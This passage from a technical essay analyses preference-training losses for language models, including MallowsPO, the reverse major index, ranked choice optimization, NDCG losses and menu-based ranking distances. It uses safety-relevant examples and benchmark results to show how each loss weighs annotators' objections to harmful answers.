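where g is the Kendall formula above for positive gaps, and g(−s) = 1 − g(s). If −2 log φ(x) equals 1 for every prompt, which means a dispersion of about 0.61, the squared Spearman loss is exactly the DPO loss. Any other fixed dispersion gives DPO with a different β. The Kendall loss has a different shape and does not reduce to DPO in this way.

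The replacement also changes what determines the gap between two answers' places. In a real ranking, the gap depends on which other answers people ranked. Chen and colleagues show that exchanging two neighbouring answers multiplies the ranking's probability by φ², but with 97 more answers between them, the factor is φ to the power 19,208. In training, there are no answers in between, and the gap depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. It can be 0.3 or 40.

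### Gaps of one, two and four places

The table shows the chance that an annotator prefers the higher-ranked of two answers. The last column uses the dispersion at which squared Spearman distance gives adjacent answers the same chance as Kendall distance does.

| Places apart | Kendall, φ = 0.5 | Squared Spearman, φ = 0.5 | Squared Spearman, φ = 0.71 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
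| 2 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.996 | 0.94 |

The original ranking of the wasps' nest answers puts the pest controller first and the petrol fifth. With a dispersion of 0.5, the Kendall formula implies that a third of annotators would prefer spraying the nest to calling the pest controller, and about one in ten would prefer the petrol. Under squared Spearman distance, a fifth would prefer spraying and one in 257 would prefer the petrol. Kendall distance therefore implies more disagreement about answers next to each other in the ranking, and much more about answers far apart.

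The choice of distance affects how training responds to a dissenting label. If the model ranks one answer four places below another and an annotator prefers the lower one, the loss is 2.3 under Kendall distance and 5.5 under squared Spearman distance. Squared Spearman distance makes the model respond more strongly to the dissenter, whether they clicked the wrong button or were the only one to notice that the favoured answer gives a dangerous dose.

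Much of the contrast comes from using the same dispersion for two distances with different scales. In the last column, where the two distances match for neighbours, the chance of preferring the petrol is 6% under Spearman distance and 11% under Kendall distance. The loss from the dissenting label under Spearman distance is 2.8.

The two formulas also describe different stages of Mallows's account. The squared Spearman formula gives the chance that a single comparison is right, before we discard contradictory sets of comparisons. The Kendall formula, which *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) also lists, gives the chance in the rankings that remain. For three answers and a dispersion of 0.5, the squared Spearman chances in the remaining rankings are 0.82 for neighbours and 0.98 for the best and worst. At the same dispersion, a single comparison under Kendall distance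 has a two in three chance of being right at every gap. A constant chance would be useless as a training loss, because widening a gap would never reduce the loss.

The two distances also differ on near-ties. As the gap between two answers shrinks to zero, the squared Spearman probability approaches one half. The Kendall formula, which Mallows derived for whole-number ranks, jumps from 0.44 to 0.56 at zero when the dispersion is 0.5. Taken literally, the formula at that dispersion cannot describe a pair in which 52% of people prefer one answer.

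A jump is awkward for training, so Chen and colleagues offer two smooth substitutes. One is a polynomial near zero. The other is σ(−log φ · s), which matches the Kendall formula at a gap of one place and gives exactly the numbers in the last column of the table. With this second substitute, the Kendall loss is the squared Spearman loss with β halved, so a developer who tunes β is no longer choosing between the two distances.

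### The experiments

The bandit experiment isolates the shape of the Kendall function, because it has no prompts and a single fixed dispersion of 0.05. Each of the five options gives a random reward. Option 1 gives 20 or 11 with equal chance, option 2 gives 30 or 3, and option 3 gives 18 or 15. Option 4 nearly always gives 15, and option 5 nearly always gives 1. Training uses 16 comparisons, each won by the option with the larger reward. At the same divergence from the reference policy, the Kendall version of MallowsPO got higher rewards than DPO, especially at small β. DPO put almost all its probability on one option, while MallowsPO spread it over several.

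The payoffs help explain why this was an advantage. The first three options are tied, since each beats the other two exactly half the time. But option 1 happened to do best in the 16 comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry fit puts it about 0.9 above options 2 and 3. With β = 0.05, that gap is enough for fully trained DPO to choose option 1 almost every time, although its average reward is 15.5 and options 2 and 3 average 16.5. Spreading the probability across options protects against treating a chance result as a preference. The sigmoid substitute could not have produced this advantage, because it would only have made MallowsPO equivalent to DPO with a larger β.

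In the IMDB experiment, GPT-2-large learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The estimated dispersion hardly varied between prompts, with nearly all the weights between 0.8 and 1.2. The squared Spearman version performed about as well as DPO. The Kendall version reached the same accuracy while staying closer to the reference model.

The results varied more on dialogue. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) comparisons and asked GPT-4 to judge its answers against those of a DPO model. They also tested it on questions from two data sets outside its training data, Stack Exchange and Stanford Human Preferences. The table shows how often each version beat DPO, with ties counted as half a win.

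| Test questions | β | Squared Spearman | Kendall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic HH | 0.1 | 57.7% | 53.3% |
| Anthropic HH | 0.5 | 50.7% | 54.3% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.1 | 54.4% | 55.8% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.5 | 55.0% | 61.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.1 | 53.3% | 54.3% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.5 | 56.0% | 56.7% |

All twelve results favour MallowsPO, and the Kendall version has the higher figure in five of the six rows, but most of the differences between the versions are small. The Anthropic HH figures are all multiples of a third of a percent, which is consistent with a sample of 300 questions, and a sample that size would give each figure a margin of error of up to six points. The results also depend on the judge. When the reward model ArmoRM replaced GPT-4, the squared Spearman version beat DPO about 70% of the time on the Anthropic HH questions.

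The largest model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. ArmoRM scored them, and training used the best and the worst. The model was tested on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with reference answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. MallowsPO raised this rate from 42.6% to 43.1%. Adding the same prompt weights to IPO, which uses a squared loss, raised it from 43.4% to 44.7%, and adding them to SimPO raised it from 50.0% to 51.9%. The squared Spearman version beat DPO in five of six combinations of β and learning rate.

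These gains cannot come from handling human disagreement better, because a single reward model ranked all the answers and the training labels therefore contained no human disagreement. Chen and colleagues leave open why the method outperforms DPO.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), several of whom also co-wrote MallowsPO, tested the prompt weights separately in *RainbowPO*. Adding the weights to DPO alone lowered the length-controlled win rate by 0.7 points with one judge and raised it by 2.3 with another. The average change over four measures was 0.16 points. Adding them last to a combination of other improvements raised the rate from 48.5% to 51.7%. The weights may help, but evidently not in every set-up.

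### What the dispersion measures

To estimate the dispersion of a prompt, Chen and colleagues look at how uncertain the language model is about each next token, meaning a word or part of a word. They measure this by entropy, which is zero when the model is certain and log k when it finds all k tokens in its vocabulary equally likely. In place of −2 log φ(x), the loss uses

weight = −φ* · log(average entropy per token / log k)

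The average covers both answers in the pair, and φ* is a constant that makes the weights average 1. The formula doesn't use any annotator's judgment.

The resulting weights mostly separate open questions from closed ones. The method gives low weights to prompts it treats as contested, including requests for ocean activities and for three bullet points on teaching a child to set the table. Prompts with high weights include the capital of Kentucky and whether the Battle of Waterloo took place in Belgium. But a prompt can have many possible answers without people disagreeing about which of two particular answers is better. There are many ways to advise someone about wasps, so the model would spread its probability over many wordings, yet almost everyone would rank the petrol answer last. A model can also give a high probability to one answer to a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly.

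Chen and colleagues checked the estimate by drawing rankings from a Kendall model with a known dispersion and recording the top and bottom item of each. The entropy of these items tracked the true dispersion closely. This shows that entropy computed from many people's choices can measure disagreement, but not that a language model's uncertainty about its next token measures the same thing.

There is some evidence for a link between model uncertainty and human disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models labelled texts under 64 different prompts, and most models' labels varied more on texts that human coders disagreed about. However, those models were judging texts, whereas MallowsPO uses a model's uncertainty when it writes. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a measure based on the probabilities that models assign to answers had a correlation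 of 0.36 with people's average scores over all examples, but the correlation fell to around zero among the examples with the most disagreement.

More yes-or-no preference data would not settle the matter. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out that such data reveal only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise, so doubling both would not change how often people prefer each answer. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the answers may be close and the annotators careful, or the answers may be far apart and the annotators erratic.

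Khorasani and colleagues' own method learns a scale for each prompt from annotators' statements of how strongly they prefer an answer. On 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, a reward model scored the resulting model's answers higher than DPO's 65% of the time, compared with 57% when the method used a constant scale. A scale that varies between prompts can therefore be useful, but they do not claim that it measures disagreement, because it also reflects errors in the models used to fit it.

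### What a lower weight does

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey by some of the same researchers, describes the weights as a way to prevent overfitting on prompts with high dispersion. They work that way at the start of training, when the gap is zero and the push on a pair is proportional to its weight. A pair with weight 0.7 then gets half the push of one with weight 1.4.

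Later, the order reverses because the weight multiplies the gap inside the sigmoid, so a pair with a low weight needs a larger gap before its loss becomes small. For weights of 0.7 and 1.4, the pair with the lower weight receives the larger push once both gaps exceed about 1.26. Chen and colleagues prove that the squared Spearman loss is equivalent to DPO with the penalty for moving away from the reference model multiplied by the weight. The penalty is therefore weakest on the prompts that the method treats as most contested.

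In the earlier example of a six-to-five vote, fully trained DPO with β = 0.1 produces A about 6 times as often as B. The ratio is 13 to 1 with a weight of 0.7 and less than 4 to 1 with a weight of 1.4. MallowsPO gives lower weights to prompts it classifies as contested, so it exaggerates narrow majorities more on those prompts.

Which effect is stronger depends on how far training goes. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, studied the same two effects by comparing whole training runs with different values of β. With β = 0.0005, a model trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to the reference model because the pushes were too weak. It moved furthest with β = 0.002, and less far with 0.01. These runs used a simple optimizer. The adaptive optimizers most developers use partly hide the effect.

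If training stops early, MallowsPO stays close to the reference model on contested prompts, so the reference model's tendencies determine what users see. The disagreement is left unlearned but is not represented. Representing it would require recording that six people preferred A and five preferred B, which is impossible with one label per pair. The theory also allows only one dispersion per prompt, so in the example of the four paraphrases, disagreement about wording would also change the weight of everyone's objection to the petrol.

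### Estimates from several annotators

Some later methods do measure disagreement from people's votes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the individual judgments in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Its method, RGPO, estimates how reliable each annotator is, infers the most probable correct label, and weights each comparison by how much the reliable annotators agree. With five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair split three to two gets 0.51. The weight multiplies the whole loss instead of the gap inside it, so a contested pair always gets a smaller push than a unanimous one with the same gap.

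On MultiPref, RGPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 35.6% with DPO to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from the inferred labels, which gave 37.5% on their own. The weights alone gave 35.8% and lowered the score on a second benchmark. The label step also discards 29% of pairs as ties, instead of 12%, so the model learns nothing from many of the disputed pairs.

RGPO assumes that each pair has a true preference and that annotators who disagree with it are less reliable. *RE-PO* (2025) also estimates each annotator's reliability, and reports a larger gain on MultiPref, from 36.7% to 41.1%. For the fever answers, such methods help if the five annotators who object to the dose are careless, but may also rate them as less reliable if they are the only ones who checked it.

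*VPO* (2024) comes closer to representing disagreement. It converts each answer's vote count into a target probability, so the model learns a moderate preference from a close vote and a strong one from a lopsided vote. The mean-and-variance reward model of Zhang and colleagues comes closer still.

None of these methods fits a Mallows dispersion to the annotators of each prompt. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses Kendall distance to fit a single dispersion for its whole evaluation, based on 15,000 judges' rankings of five models, but does not use it in the loss. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) trains on longer rankings with another distance, the reverse major index.

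Estimating a separate dispersion for each prompt would require several people, more than most data sets provide, to rank the same answers. For a single pair, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of an estimated preference share as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true share and m is the number of annotators. With four annotators, as in MultiPref, and an evenly divided population, the standard error is 25 percentage points, and all four will agree one time in eight.

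## Ranked choice training: a distance that counts from the top

Fitting a dispersion to each prompt would take several annotators, but developers can learn more from a single annotator by showing more than two answers at once. *Beyond Pairwise*, by Yuxuan Tang and Yifan Feng, proposes ranked choice preference optimization, in which an annotator sees a set of answers and picks the best one, or the best k in order. A choice model gives the probability of every possible pick, and training maximizes the probability of the picks in the data. With two answers and the Bradley-Terry model, the method is DPO.

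Tang and Feng try two choice models. One is the multinomial logit, which becomes the Plackett-Luce model when annotators make several picks in order. The other is a Mallows model with a new distance, the reverse major index.

### The reverse major index

Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, define this distance by scanning an annotator's ranking from the top. Wherever an answer stands directly above one that the central ranking prefers, the distance grows by the number of places remaining below it. If π(i) is the central place of the answer that the annotator puts in place i, then

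R = Σ (n − i), over every i from 1 to n − 1 with π(i) > π(i + 1)

With five answers, a disagreement between first and second place adds 4 to the distance, one between second and third adds 3, one between third and fourth adds 2, and one between fourth and fifth adds 1. For example, if the central ranking is A, B, C, D, E, then the ranking E, B, C, D, A becomes 5, 2, 3, 4, 1. The numbers fall from 5 to 2 at the top, which adds 4, and from 4 to 1 at the bottom, which adds 1.

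| Annotator's ranking | Kendall | Reverse major index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B, A, C, D, E (top two swapped) | 1 | 4 |
| A, B, C, E, D (bottom two swapped) | 1 | 1 |
| E, A, B, C, D (worst moved to the top) | 4 | 4 |
| E, B, C, D, A (best and worst exchanged) | 7 | 5 |
| B, C, D, E, A (best moved to the bottom) | 4 | 1 |

A swap at the top now counts four times as much as a swap at the bottom, which none of the five earlier distances allows. But the last row is a serious problem for safety. In the fever example, the annotators who think A recommends an unsafe dose give the ranking in that row, and their distance from A, B, C, D, E is only 1. Someone who swaps A and B because they find B a little clearer is at a distance of 4.

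This happens because the index compares only neighbours. B, C, D and E are still in the central order, so the only disagreement it counts is at the very bottom, where E is directly above A. The further the favourite, A, falls, the smaller the distance. It is 4 if A drops to second place, 3 if it drops to third, 2 to fourth and 1 to last. Kendall distance gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the same drops.

Under both distances, exactly four of the 120 rankings are at distance 1 from the centre. For Kendall distance, these are the rankings that swap two neighbouring answers. For the reverse major index, they are the rankings that move A, B, C or D to the bottom and keep the others in order, so the smallest disagreement is to consider one answer the worst and accept the order of the rest.

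Feng and Tang argue that deviations at the top of a ranking matter more to people than deviations at the bottom, and that their distance reflects this while Kendall's does not. This holds for swaps between neighbours, but not for what a user sees when the system shows only the top answer. Measured from the ranking A, B, C, D, E, the ranking A, C, B, D, E keeps A on top and has a distance of 3, while B, C, D, E, A puts B on top and has a distance of 1.

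As Feng and Tang note, the distance is also not symmetric, so it is not a metric. The ranking B, C, D, E, A is at a distance of 1 from the central ranking A, B, C, D, E, but if the two swap roles, the distance is 4. This changes which ranking wins. Suppose eight of the eleven annotators think the fever answer A is unsafe and give the ranking B, C, D, E, A, while the other three give A, B, C, D, E. The total distance is 8 × 1 = 8 with A, B, C, D, E as the centre, 3 × 4 = 12 with B, C, D, E, A as the centre, and at least 11 with any other centre. The consensus ranking therefore puts A first, although eight annotators put it last. Under any metric, the consensus would be the ranking those eight gave.

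With n answers, just over 1/n of the annotators is enough to keep A on top in this way, the same share that was enough to remove A from the top under squared Spearman distance.

### Why the choice probabilities are simple

A Mallows model describes whole rankings, but an annotator who picks one answer from a set reveals only part of a ranking. The probability of that pick is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that place the chosen answer above the others in the set. With Kendall distance, this sum is laborious to compute even for a single pick. Feng and Tang cite an algorithm that relies on a fast Fourier transform, but know of no effective method for fitting such a model to picks.

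With the reverse major index, the sum reduces to a short formula. If the central ranking puts an answer in place i among the M answers in the set, then

P(pick) = φ^(i − 1) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(M − 1))

Answers outside the set don't affect the choice probabilities. With five answers and a dispersion of 0.5, annotators pick A 52% of the time, B 26%, C 13%, D 6% and E 3%. A similar formula applies when annotators rank their top k answers.

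When the set contains only two answers, whichever they are, the central favourite wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), which is two thirds at this dispersion. In the wasps' nest example, the model implies that a third of annotators would prefer burning the nest with petrol to calling a pest controller if they saw only those two answers, which is hard to believe when only 3% would pick the petrol out of all five. *Beyond Pairwise* presents it as an advantage that the model uses only the order of the answers, because errors in the size of a score then do no harm.

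Unlike most of the evidence on preference training, Feng and Tang's own tests used human rankings. They took 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and worked out what each person would pick from various menus. When the training data covered only a few menus, their model predicted picks from other menus better than a Kendall-based Mallows model or a Plackett-Luce model did. It also recovered the same central ranking whether it was given people's top one, two or three choices. Ranked choice training uses one central ranking per prompt, but Feng and Tang warn that a model with one central ranking suits groups that roughly agree, and they recommend a mixture of several for groups that do not.

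### The training loss

As in MallowsPO, the DPO reward stands in for an answer's place in the central ranking, and the language model's own uncertainty stands in for the dispersion. When an annotator picks one answer, the loss is then −log φ(x) times the number of other answers that the model scores above the pick, plus a constant. A count like this changes in jumps, which gives training no direction in which to improve, so Tang and Feng replace each yes-or-no with a sigmoid:

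Best answer only: −log φ(x) · Σ σ(r(y) − r(pick)), over the other answers y

Best two in order: −log φ(x) · [(n − 1) · σ(r(second) − r(first)) + Σ σ(r(y) − r(second))], over the answers y that the annotator did not pick

The extra weight for the top, n − 1, appears only in the second loss. When the set has two answers, the loss before smoothing counts the judgments that the model's ranking contradicts. If annotators compare every pair, minimizing that count gives the Kemeny ranking, so the pairwise version of the method is closer to Kendall distance than to a distance that gives the top extra weight.

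The sigmoid also limits the influence of any one label. Suppose the model scores the rejected answer 4 higher than the preferred one. DPO then pushes the scores towards the labelled order with a strength of 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. The smoothed pairwise loss pushes with a strength of 0.02, before the weight for dispersion, and pushes hardest when the scores are equal. Under the smoothed loss, a label that contradicts an order the model already strongly favours has almost no effect, whether the label is a mistake or a sound objection.

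The smoothed loss also favors narrow majorities. For a vote of six to five, the DPO loss was lowest at a score gap of about 0.18. The smoothed loss is proportional to 6σ(−gap) + 5σ(gap), which equals 5 + σ(−gap) and keeps falling as the gap grows. The model would therefore keep moving toward treating the six votes as unanimous until training ended.

Labels that name only the best two answers omit much of the ranking. If an annotator picks A and then B from five answers, the loss compares A with B at weight 4, and B with each of C, D and E at weight 1. It doesn't compare A directly with C, D or E, or compare those three with each other. Two annotators who pick the same top two therefore give the same label, even if one puts the petrol answer last and the other prefers it to a refusal.

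The missing comparisons can decide which answer comes first. The eight annotators who think the fever answer A is unsafe would pick B and then C. Their labels compare C with A, for a total weight of 8, but never B with A. The three who like A would pick A and then B, for a weight of 12. The loss is lowest when A ranks first, with or without the sigmoids. If all eleven had named only their favourite, B would have won by eight to three, so asking for a second choice reversed the result. The multinomial logit would put B first, because it compares each pick with every answer still available, including A.

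### The experiments

*Beyond Pairwise* tests the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each model wrote five answers to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked them. DPO and the pairwise version trained on the best and worst answers, and the other versions on the first few places of the ranking. GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained models' answers against those of older GPT-4 models, on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems. The results for Llama are:

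| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Reverse major index, best and worst | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Reverse major index, best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Reverse major index, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |
| Reverse major index, top three | 52.6% | 41.1% | 37.7% |
| Reverse major index, top four | 51.1% | 39.9% | 37.4% |
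| Multinomial logit, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |

The top-two version beats DPO by 12.8 points on the plain AlpacaEval win rate, but by only 0.7 points after correcting for length, so most of the gain probably comes from longer answers. SimPO has the highest length-controlled win rate of the methods tested, at 44.2%.

Little of the gain can come from weighting the top. The pairwise version has no such weight and trains on the same pairs as DPO, yet it alone achieves 8.5 of the 12.8 points. The single-pick version, also without the weight, reaches 10.9. Going from a single pick to the top two adds 1.8 points, barely more than the standard error of each win rate, which is about 1.7. The shape of the loss seems to matter more than the distance from which Tang and Feng derived it.

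The results also don't settle how many picks to ask for. Two picks work best on AlpacaEval and three on Arena-Hard, but the differences are small. Tang and Feng suggest that annotators find lower places harder to order, so a longer ranking would add noise. That is plausible for people, but a reward model supplied every ranking in these experiments, so they contain no disagreement between people. None of the benchmarks tests safety.

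Splitting each top-two label into the seven pairs it implies made DPO perform worse. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 38.5% and its Arena-Hard rate to 29.6%, and training took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 for the ranked choice versions. With about 40% of the training set, the top-two ranked choice version performed about as well as DPO did with all of it.

On the other two models, the comparison with DPO is mixed:

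| Model | Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | DPO | 56.1% | 58.0% | 59.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Top two | 59.8% | 55.6% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 19.9% | 23.3% | 16.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Top two | 37.6% | 29.6% | 16.9% |

On AlpacaEval, Mistral's gain remains after correcting for length, but Gemma's becomes a loss. The results also depend on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged Llama's Arena-Hard answers, the pairwise version scored highest at 27.4%, followed by DPO at 25.9% and the top-two version at 25.8%.

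Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, independently tested the method on models without earlier instruction training. They used 1,675 prompts for which a reward model had given five answers clearly different scores. Ranked choice training with the reverse major index beat a Plackett-Luce version of DPO on all four models whose written answers were judged. On Llama-3.2-3B, answers from the model trained with ranked choice beat the untrained model's 83% of the time, against 69% for the Plackett-Luce version.

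However, the reverse major index was no better than Plackett-Luce at identifying the best answer, a test on which a loss that favours the top should have had an advantage. Haldar and colleagues also checked how often a trained model gave the best of five existing answers the highest probability per token, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 29.8% with the reverse major index and 30.5% with Plackett-Luce. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rates were 24.1% and 24.7%.

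The paper's own method, f-RPO, produced higher win rates than either. It gives each place in the ranking one weight for raising an answer's probability and another for lowering it. With five answers, its formulas give the best answer 40% of the raising weight and the worst 54% of the lowering weight, so the loss strongly emphasizes the bottom of the ranking as well as the top. The loss also has a different shape, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

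### Other losses that favour the top

*K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also trains on the order of the first K items and ignores the order of the rest. Its loss is the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the top K, the same formula as the multinomial logit version of ranked choice training. The method sets K for each query according to how confident the language model is that items are relevant, and begins training with small values of K.

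They give two reasons for ignoring the tail: users look only at the first few results, and feedback on the rest is imprecise. Both make sense for product search and recommendation, the tasks they built the method for. A shopper looking for headphones loses nothing if two irrelevant products are in the wrong order. But the tail of the wasps' nest answers contains a refusal and an answer that suggests petrol, which is a fire hazard. Annotators may be surer about the petrol answer than about any answer ranked above it.

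Another approach keeps the whole ranking but gives lower places less weight. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, train on normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure of search results. Each answer has a quality label ψ between 0 and 1, and an answer in place i contributes

(2^ψ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

The score is the sum of these contributions divided by the largest sum any order could reach. The divisor log₂(i + 1) is 1 for first place, about 1.6 for second and 2.6 for fifth.

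Unlike the reverse major index, this measure penalizes a large fall from the top more than a small one. Suppose answers A to E have quality labels of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Swapping the top two then lowers the score by 5.0%, and swapping the bottom two lowers it by 0.4%. Moving the best answer to the bottom lowers it by 12.7%, moving the worst to the top by 22.1%, and swapping the best and worst by 27.2%. The penalty for a swap is smaller when the answers are closer in quality, so swapping two nearly equal answers lowers the score only a little, even when one is in first place. But the measure needs a quality label for each answer, which a ranking alone doesn't provide.

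An earlier version of the method, *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (2024), took the labels from a reward model. It trained Qwen2-0.5B on eight answers per prompt. On AlpacaEval, the trained model's answers beat those of the model before preference training 61.6% of the time. DPO reached 58.0% when trained on the best and worst answers, and 57.2% when trained on all pairs. Like the reverse major index, NDCG changes in jumps, so training uses a smooth approximation. Making the approximation closer to NDCG tended to lower performance, which suggests that the smoothing contributes to the result.

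In the same experiments, the win rate according to a separate preference model fell from 64.3% to 61.9% when the loss counted only the first four of the eight places.

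## Distances built from the answer that is shown

The reverse major index and NDCG both give extra weight to the top of a ranking, but neither bases that weight on how a system picks the answer it shows. Voting theorists and economists have built distances that do, by measuring how often two rankings would lead to different picks. Deriving such a distance requires changing one of the conditions from which Kemeny derived his.

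### Cheaper swaps further down

Kemeny's condition about rankings that lie between two others requires each such ranking to be on a shortest route from one to the other, which forces all swaps of neighbours to have the same weight. Farnoud and colleagues require only that, when two rankings disagree on more than one pair, at least one ranking between them lies on a shortest route. They also drop the fixed unit and let two different rankings be at distance zero. The distances that meet these conditions are exactly the weighted Kendall distances, which give each pair of neighbouring places its own weight. The distance between two rankings is the smallest total weight of any series of neighbour swaps that turns one into the other. If swapping first and second place has weight 1 and swapping second and third has weight ½, the two routes from C, B, A to A, B, C have total weights 2.5 and 2, so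 the distance is 2.

When swaps lower in the ranking have smaller weights, the series of swaps with the smallest total weight is easy to find. It moves the answer that belongs in first place to the top, then the answer that belongs in second place to second, and so on. This order keeps the swaps as far down the ranking as possible.

Falling prices also make low placements count for less. Farnoud and colleagues present this as a way to discount negative outliers, and give an example with five voters:

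- D, A, B, E, C
- D, B, A, C, E
- A, D, E, B, C
- B, C, A, E, D
- E, C, A, B, D

No voter ranks A below third, while two voters rank D first and two rank it last. The Kemeny ranking is A, D, B, E, C. If a swap at each position counts two thirds as much as a swap one position higher, the consensus becomes D, A, B, E, C, with a total weighted distance of 10.5 against 10.6 for the Kemeny ranking. This weighting suits web pages, which get most of their visitors when they are at the top of the results. But if the two voters put D last because it is dangerous, the weighting wrongly discounts their objection.

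The weights on swaps between adjacent places need not decrease from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Farnoud and colleagues remark that readers of a ranking of a hundred cities may care more about the best ten and the worst ten than about the middle. For five answers, weights of 3, 1, 1 and 3 would emphasize the top and bottom in the same way. A developer could also give weight only to swaps between third and fourth place, and the distance would then count the answers that fell from the top three into the bottom two. But each weight is tied to a place, so it stays the same from prompt to prompt, even though one prompt may have harmful answers in the last two places and another may have no harmful answers.

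Kumar and Vassilvitskii use position weights differently. Each answer gets the average weight of the positions it crossed between the two rankings, or 1 if it has not moved. Each pair of answers that the rankings put in opposite order adds the product of the two answers' averages to the distance. The result violates the triangle inequality, although they state that it satisfies it. With position weights of 1 and ½, the distance from A, B, C to C, B, A is 2.06 directly but only 1.125 + 0.25 = 1.375 by way of C, A, B. Their proof treats the averages as fixed weights on the answers, but the averages change with the two rankings being compared.

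Without the triangle inequality, the consensus can differ from a ranking that a majority of annotators share exactly. Suppose six annotators give A, B, C and five give C, B, A. The consensus under this distance is A, C, B, whose total distance from the annotators' rankings is 7.1, compared with 10.3 for A, B, C.

Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, adapt these weights so that they shrink by a constant factor at each place. They want to measure how far a ranking such as a university league table would change if someone weighted the criteria differently, which doesn't require the triangle inequality. With weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, swapping the first two of four items adds ¼ to the distance, and swapping the last two adds 1/64. The distance never exceeds 9/8, however long the list, so swapping the top two items produces more than a fifth of the largest possible disagreement.

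All these weights leave open how steeply the prices should fall.

### Counting menus

*A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2022) compares two rankings by the choices they lead to. A menu is any subset of at least two answers, and a person picks the answer they rank highest on it. The top-difference distance adds 2 for each menu where the two rankings lead to different picks, counting 1 for each pick.

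With five answers there are 26 menus. Swapping the top two answers changes the pick in the eight menus that contain both. Swapping the bottom two changes it only in the menu of just those two. Each changed menu adds 2 to the distance, so the distances are 16 and 2, while the Kendall distance is 1 for both swaps. Nishimura and Ok compare this with the 2020 American presidential election. Two Trump supporters who disagreed about the Green and Libertarian candidates cast the same vote, while two people who disagreed about Trump and Biden voted differently. The Kendall distance is the same for both pairs.

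Aveni and colleagues generalize the distance by giving each menu size its own weight. If only menus of two count, the distance is twice the Kendall distance. The table shows the number of menus in which each annotator's pick differs from the pick under the reference ranking A, B, C, D, E. These are the original wasps' nest answers, with the pest controller first and the petrol last.

| Annotator's ranking | Menus of two (10) | Menus of three (10) | Menus of four (5) | All five (1) |
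| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, A, C, D, E (top two swapped) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A, B, C, E, D (bottom two swapped) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E, A, B, C, D (worst moved to the top) | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| E, B, C, D, A (best and worst exchanged) | 7 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| B, C, D, E, A (best moved to the bottom) | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Moving the best answer to the bottom now counts at least as much as swapping it with its neighbour, whereas under the reverse major index it counted only a quarter as much. In the full menu, though, the annotator who would show the petrol answer is no further from the reference than the one who would show the instructions for spraying.

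### Best-of-N

In best-of-N, a system draws N answers and shows the user the one that the reward model scores highest. A disagreement about how to order the N answers therefore matters to the user only if it changes which one the system shows.

Take n possible answers and menus of k, and swap the answers in places i and i + 1. The pick changes only if the menu contains both of them and nothing ranked above them. The other k − 2 answers must then come from the n − i − 1 that stand below the pair. The swap therefore changes the pick in

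C(n − i − 1, k − 2) of C(n, k) menus

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For five answers, this gives:

| Menu size | Places 1 and 2 | Places 2 and 3 | Places 3 and 4 | Places 4 and 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 3 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | always | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The more candidates a system chooses from before it shows one, the less the order of the low-ranked candidates matters. With 100 possible answers and menus of ten, swapping the first two changes the pick about 350 times as often as swapping the 50th and 51st.

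A language model can also produce the same answer twice, which the formula does not allow. If it draws N answers independently, the chance that the swap changes the pick is

T^N − (T − p)^N − (T − q)^N + (T − p − q)^N

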